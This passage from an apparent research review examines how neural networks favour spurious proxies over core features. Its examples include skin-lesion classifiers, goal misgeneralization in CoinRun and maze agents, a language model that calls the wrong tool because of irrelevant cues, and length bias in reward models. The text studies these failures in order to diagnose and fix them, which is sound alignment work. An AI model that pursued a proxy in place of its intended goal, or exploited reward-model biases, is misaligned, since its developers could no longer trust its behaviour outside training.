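The core feature may also be present but hard to separate from the proxy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, examines this in photographs of skin lesions. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and the proxy is a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin. Patches appear in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To get a balanced set, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images. The table gives test accuracy.

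| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group with the lowest initial accuracy, malignant lesions without a patch, gained 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch lost 17 and became the new worst group. Average accuracy across these two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Malignant images make up 12% of the training set, so a lower threshold for predicting "malignant" seems to account for much of the change.

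The images with patches are harder to interpret. The original network was almost equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, which suggests that it did not count the patch strongly toward "benign". After retraining, the network was far more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one, in both classes. One possible reason is that the benign images have real patches and the malignant ones have pasted patches, so a last layer that could tell real from pasted would have a new proxy for the label.

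Le and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a score. Some entries of the representation responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, including the weights on entries that responded only to the patch. But it kept some entries that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. In some images, the retrained classifier still gave weight to the patch. The researchers caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the results may not hold on other datasets.

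To recover features that a network discards before its last layer, Hameed and colleagues join the outputs of all the layers and fit a linear classifier to group-balanced data. A penalty pushes all the weights on an unhelpful feature toward zero together. They then keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to those. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs. HAM10000 is another set of skin images.

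| Dataset | DFR, last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

The evidence that networks discard important features is therefore fairly weak. The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the variation between runs, and the CelebA result is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because proxies are easy to read there.

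### How a proxy slows down core learning

The experiments so far mostly look at a network after training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tracks how a network learns the core feature and the proxy during training. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. In one setup, the label is the product of ten entries and the proxy is the product of four others. A product of more entries is harder to learn, so changing the number of entries controls the difficulty of each feature exactly.

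The network learned the core feature more slowly when the proxy was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a proxy almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning. Strengthening the proxy's correlation with the label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which training times rose sharply.

A short calculation accounts for part of the delay. Let ρ again be the share of training examples where the proxy matches the label.

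1. Suppose part of the network has learned the proxy, and the rest has learned nothing yet. With the best possible score, it gives probability ρ to the label that the proxy predicts.
2. With the logistic loss, the strength of the update from an example is proportional to the probability given to the wrong label. That is 1 − ρ for majority examples and ρ for minority examples.
3. Averaged over both groups, this is ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ).
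4. Without the proxy, the network would start with a probability of one half for each label, so the average would be 1/2.

The updates that build the core feature are therefore multiplied by 4ρ(1 − ρ). At 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, this factor is 0.19, so the core feature initially develops about five times more slowly. At 100% agreement, the factor is zero. This fits the Dominoes results, where a new last layer could recover much more at 99% agreement than at 100%.

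In the experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement. It used a separate set of units for this, while the units that had learned the proxy mostly kept it. Last-layer retraining then worked by lowering the weights on the proxy's units. Qiu and colleagues found a similar separation on image datasets, where few units had large weights in both a last layer retrained for the core feature and one retrained for the proxy. The entries that respond to both lesions and patches suggest that this separation isn't universal.

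A network doesn't always learn the proxy before the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also tested functions that a network learns in stages, one term at a time, and the network learned the core feature and the proxy in parallel. Just Train Twice upweights the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies. In this case, those examples no longer identified the minority group well, and upweighting them didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

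The theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar describes an extreme case of this delay, in which a two-layer network has to compute XOR (whether two of its d inputs differ) while a third input serves as the proxy. The theorem applies when the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows.

At first, the core feature and the proxy can both grow exponentially, but the updates give the proxy a head start larger by a factor of roughly √d. Once the proxy produces confident scores on the majority, the updates to the core feature become exponentially small. At the end of the period the theorem covers, the weights for the core feature are only slightly larger than at the start, so a new last layer couldn't recover much of the core feature.

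The theorem doesn't say whether the network learns the core feature later, or how well.

For a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer a calculation and simulations instead of a full proof. The proxy's score then stops growing at $\gamma^*=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, so the updates to the core feature stay weak but no longer shrink. For a single simplified unit, the core feature grows exponentially at the rate $R=2\rho(1-\rho)\gamma^*$ and overtakes the proxy after a time

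$$\tau^*=\frac{1}{R}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^*}}{s},$$

where s is the initial size of the core feature's weights and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses s = 0.001.

| Proxy agrees with label (ρ) | Strength of core updates, 4ρ(1 − ρ) | Time until core overtakes proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 18 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 27 |
| 99% | 0.040 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 571 |

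In this simplified model, rarer exceptions delay learning of the core feature but don't prevent it. The simulations partly support this. With enough exceptions, several units learned the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. But in a run with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the core feature remained suppressed, so even twice the share of exceptions in Waterbirds doesn't guarantee that a network learns the core feature in the time available.

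The networks in both of these studies train on new examples at every step, so they can't memorize the exceptions. Training on Waterbirds repeats the same 240 exceptions many times, so a network can memorize them instead of learning the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel find that slower learning of the core feature leads to worse results when data are limited. Memorization may also be why Shah and colleagues' networks, which trained on a fixed dataset, never used the banded inputs even when the simple input was imperfect.

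### Conditions that favor the core feature

The most important condition for learning the core feature is that the training data include enough different examples where the proxy fails that memorizing them is harder than learning the feature. Without any such examples, the core feature may still be decodable, but more because of earlier training or general-purpose features than because of the task.

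The core feature should also be only moderately harder to learn than the proxy. This is hard to judge by eye, but Hermann and Lampinen suggest checking how well each feature can be decoded from an untrained network, since this predicted which one the trained network would favor. If labels are noisy, the core feature should still predict them at least as well as the proxy. That is likely when the labels are bird species, but less certain when they are judgments such as whether a comment is toxic.

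Pretraining can make up for a small training set, as it does on Waterbirds, but only if it suits the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on features learned from ImageNet alone, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.1%, compared with 85.0% for a network trained on CelebA from random weights.

Finally, training has to continue long enough for the network to learn the core feature after the proxy. A few passes over the data can be enough for pretrained networks, but networks trained from scratch may need much longer, especially when exceptions are rare. If a new last layer performs poorly on such a network, it is worth testing later checkpoints before concluding that the network can't learn the feature.

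## Whether the finding extends to language models and learned goals

A classifier gives one answer per input, while an agent takes a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for certain outcomes. Training adjusts its policy, the network that turns observations into actions, to increase this reward. If the intended goal usually coincides with something easier to pursue, the agent may learn to pursue the easier thing instead.

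Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. To tell the two apart, they compare how well the agent's path fits with pursuing some goal and with following an unoptimized rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behavior for a path to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for an agent that had only memorized its moves.

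Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is exactly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give a model an imperfect version of the goal they intend.

The image experiments suggest that a misgeneralizing agent may represent the intended goal but give it too little influence over its actions. If so, a small change to the network might redirect the agent without teaching it the goal from scratch. Results on classifying birds and hair color can't establish this. That would require separate evidence that the agent represents the intended goal, that training produced the representation, that the policy underuses it, and that reweighting is enough to correct the behavior.

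### Coins and cheese

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right had been a perfect proxy for getting the coin during training, because both earned the same reward in every level.

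Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent generalized to coins anywhere.

Other proxies were more persistent. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. As they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

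Behavior gives little evidence about whether the CoinRun agent represented the coin it ran past. The agent missed the coin slightly less often than one that ignored the coin would have. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar advantage of 3.63 percentage points over a baseline, but notes that this could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the coin could still be decodable, as the 7s and 9s were in the Dominoes experiments.

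### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depended partly on the layout.

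About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers corresponding to positions in the maze, and in these 11 the values were high near the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

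Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. This worked better for some locations than others. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network seems to have other ways of tracking the cheese.

This is fairly good evidence that an agent can represent the intended goal, and even use it, while often going somewhere else. But the corner was an imperfect proxy, because the agent had to find the cheese among 25 squares. Training therefore gave it some reason to track the cheese, unlike the CoinRun agent, whose proxy was perfect. Mini and colleagues also didn't retrain any part of the network, so they didn't test whether a new last layer would make the agent go to the cheese reliably.

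The replacement experiment is more informative than decoding alone, because decoding can be too easy in a maze. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a probe that predicted how long it takes to reach a goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a trained representation, and it did equally well on the goal's raw coordinates and on a random projection.

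### Training where the two goals part

Since a few exceptions helped so much in CoinRun, an obvious remedy is to find levels where the proxy and the goal part and train on them more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this without naming the proxy. They use regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy in a level x:

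$$G(\pi,x)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',x)-V(\pi,x),$$

where V is the expected reward. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible,

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{x}G(\pi,x).$$

This is close to group DRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss. Regret measures each level against the best attainable result, which is the correction Słowik and Bottou suggested for group DRO. A level that no policy can solve therefore has zero regret and doesn't draw training away from the others.

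Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proxy and the goal call for different behavior in 1% of training levels, and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average reward. A policy that follows the proxy and earns nothing in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may accept it. Its regret in those levels can be as high as 1, so minimax regret training to the same precision would reject it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both points in general form. Their proofs cover which policies each objective allows, but don't predict which one a network will learn.

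They tested the idea in three small maze games, varying the share of training levels in which the proxy and the goal diverge. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be for ordinary training to produce the intended behavior.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
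| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Ordinary training used newly generated levels throughout, so memorized exceptions can't explain its failures. The more likely cause is that rare levels gave only a weak training signal, and much longer training did help slightly in the dish game.

The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. In the first game, all of them generalized correctly with 1% of such levels. The strongest version also randomly edited stored levels and calculated the best attainable reward exactly. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

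Developers can rarely calculate the best possible reward exactly outside simple games. When the version with edits estimated it from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in the rare levels, so the estimate could be too low there. The approach also assumes that developers can train the agent in the rare levels and that the reward is correct in them. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that when two goals call for the same behavior in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent with the wrong one.

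As with group DRO, these methods train every layer, so their success doesn't show whether the failing agent already represented the cheese.

Earlier training can also limit what later training corrects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. The agents still preferred features of the first target after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, such as color, the agents also learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Training on corrected examples may therefore add the intended goal without removing the proxy.

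### Facts missing from a language model's answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models encode facts that they fail to give as answers. They asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured

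$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

External scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on the model's activations for other questions. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

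One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts and gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Ranking the answers by probability put 3 of 8 pairs of answers in the right order. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true put 5 pairs in the right order, and the probe ordered all 8 correctly.

On average across the models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the samples often didn't include the correct answer. When the correct answer was added to the samples, accuracy reached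 32.0%.

For facts, the result supports the first part of the hypothesis, that information can be decodable and still be missing from the output. But the probe only had to recognize a correct answer when given one, while the model had to produce it. Last-layer retraining keeps the task the same. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't identify a proxy that outweighed the correct answers, and they tested factual knowledge, such as who makes a bus, rather than learned goals.

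### Cues that trigger the wrong tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a proxy in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The model could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index entry, to every factual question.

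After training, adding the same tag to school mathematics problems raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it). Testing only the final answers would therefore have missed most of the problem.

They also varied how often another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, appeared with questions that called for search. The table shows how much this cue increased searching on harder mathematics problems.

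| Training examples with the cue that called for search | Increase in search rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%, but the exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. Cues for code produced much weaker effects. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of progress on mathematics during training, whereas its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Like the agents in CoinRun, the model picked up a misleading cue for a task it had learned to do well.

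The model may have searched rarely without the tag because it could still tell mathematics from factual questions, or because it had learned only to search when it saw the tag. Testing factual questions without the tag would help separate the two explanations.

The problem almost disappeared when a second language model judged every tool call and each call it labeled unnecessary reduced the training reward by 0.5. Yang and colleagues cite group DRO and last-layer retraining but test neither.

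### Preference training and reward models

Developers also train language models on human choices between two responses. They often first train a reward model to score the preferred response higher, then use its scores as the reward for further training. Length is one possible proxy for quality. In three datasets that pair text with images, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) finds that the preferred response was longer in 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs.

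Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the group DRO objective to a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. If only the last layer changes, and the model starts with no preference among responses, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,w\cdot(z_{+}-z_{-})}\right)\right],$$

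where $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, w is the last layer's weights, and β is a constant. This is ordinary group DRO for a linear classifier whose inputs are differences between representations.

Training on survey data about global opinions improved results for the worst-performing groups. But these groups were populations with different opinions, and the prompt specified which population the model should answer for, whereas all the groups in Waterbirds share the same core feature. Better results for a population therefore don't show that the model had been giving too much weight to a proxy even though it had learned what makes a response good.

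To test that, researchers could freeze a reward model and refit its last layer on pairs in which the longer response is preferred half the time, but none of these studies does so. Balancing length could also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response. Length can carry real information about quality, much as negation words carry information about the label in MultiNLI.

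The same paper argues that reward models rely on several correlated proxies, so correcting for one can make the models rely more on others. Balancing them all quickly becomes impractical because ten yes-or-no proxies and two labels make 2,048 groups. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead specifies qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and treats the proxies as unknown. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) recovers the non-proxy variables from the data and trains reward models on them. This builds a new representation, so it doesn't test whether the old one was good enough.

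Some training sets contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, so there is nothing to balance. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers data in which every example comes from the same persona, such as an educator. Training on such data can push the model toward that persona on all prompts, including unrelated ones.

### Where the analogy weakens

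A policy's last layer chooses between actions, not goals. Suppose the cheese is to the right but the only path to it starts by going left. A network can represent the cheese's position perfectly without computing that the first move should be left. If the earlier layers compute only the route to the corner, a new last layer can't easily supply the route to the cheese. It would need to decode the next move toward the cheese, which is much harder to compute than the cheese's location.

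Different parts of an agent can also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall. Correcting one part would not necessarily correct the other.

In language models, the relevant computation can span many layers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) replaced a model's activation at one layer with the one that normally accompanies a different answer. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations in all the remaining layers. Adding a steering vector, a fixed direction meant to change the answer, worked much better, but only when the vector was 26 or 77 times as large as the typical natural change.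 So an edit can redirect a model without recreating the state that normally leads to the new behavior.

Methods that change many layers offer more control but are less useful for diagnosing which features a model already has. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) shifts which features a model relies on by adding small trainable updates to its attention and feed-forward layers while keeping the original weights frozen. Those updates could create new features as well as reweight existing ones.

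Generated text adds another complication because each word becomes input for the next step. A small change to the last layer could alter an early word and, with it, all the later reasoning. It is therefore useful that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes for goal-relevant information both before and after the model reasons. Agents in games have a similar problem, since a different move leads to situations that may not appear in the refitting data.

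A concept can be perfectly decodable from a model without being one of the model's goals. An agent trained to avoid coins has to track them as carefully as one trained to collect them. A language model may likewise represent the goals of a user, its developers and a character in a story without pursuing any of them. Evidence that a represented concept is a goal has to come from how the representation affects the model's actions across different situations.

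The work on the maze agent provides some of that evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the representation came from training or whether reweighting would be enough. CoinRun would allow a more direct test. Researchers could freeze a policy trained with the coin always at the right, then fit a new last layer on situations from levels with randomly placed coins, each labeled with the best move toward the coin. They could compare this agent on new levels with agents made the same way from an untrained network and from a network trained with randomly placed coins. If the refitted agent collected far more coins than the one made from the untrained network, its original training had probably taught it much of what it needed to pursue the coin.
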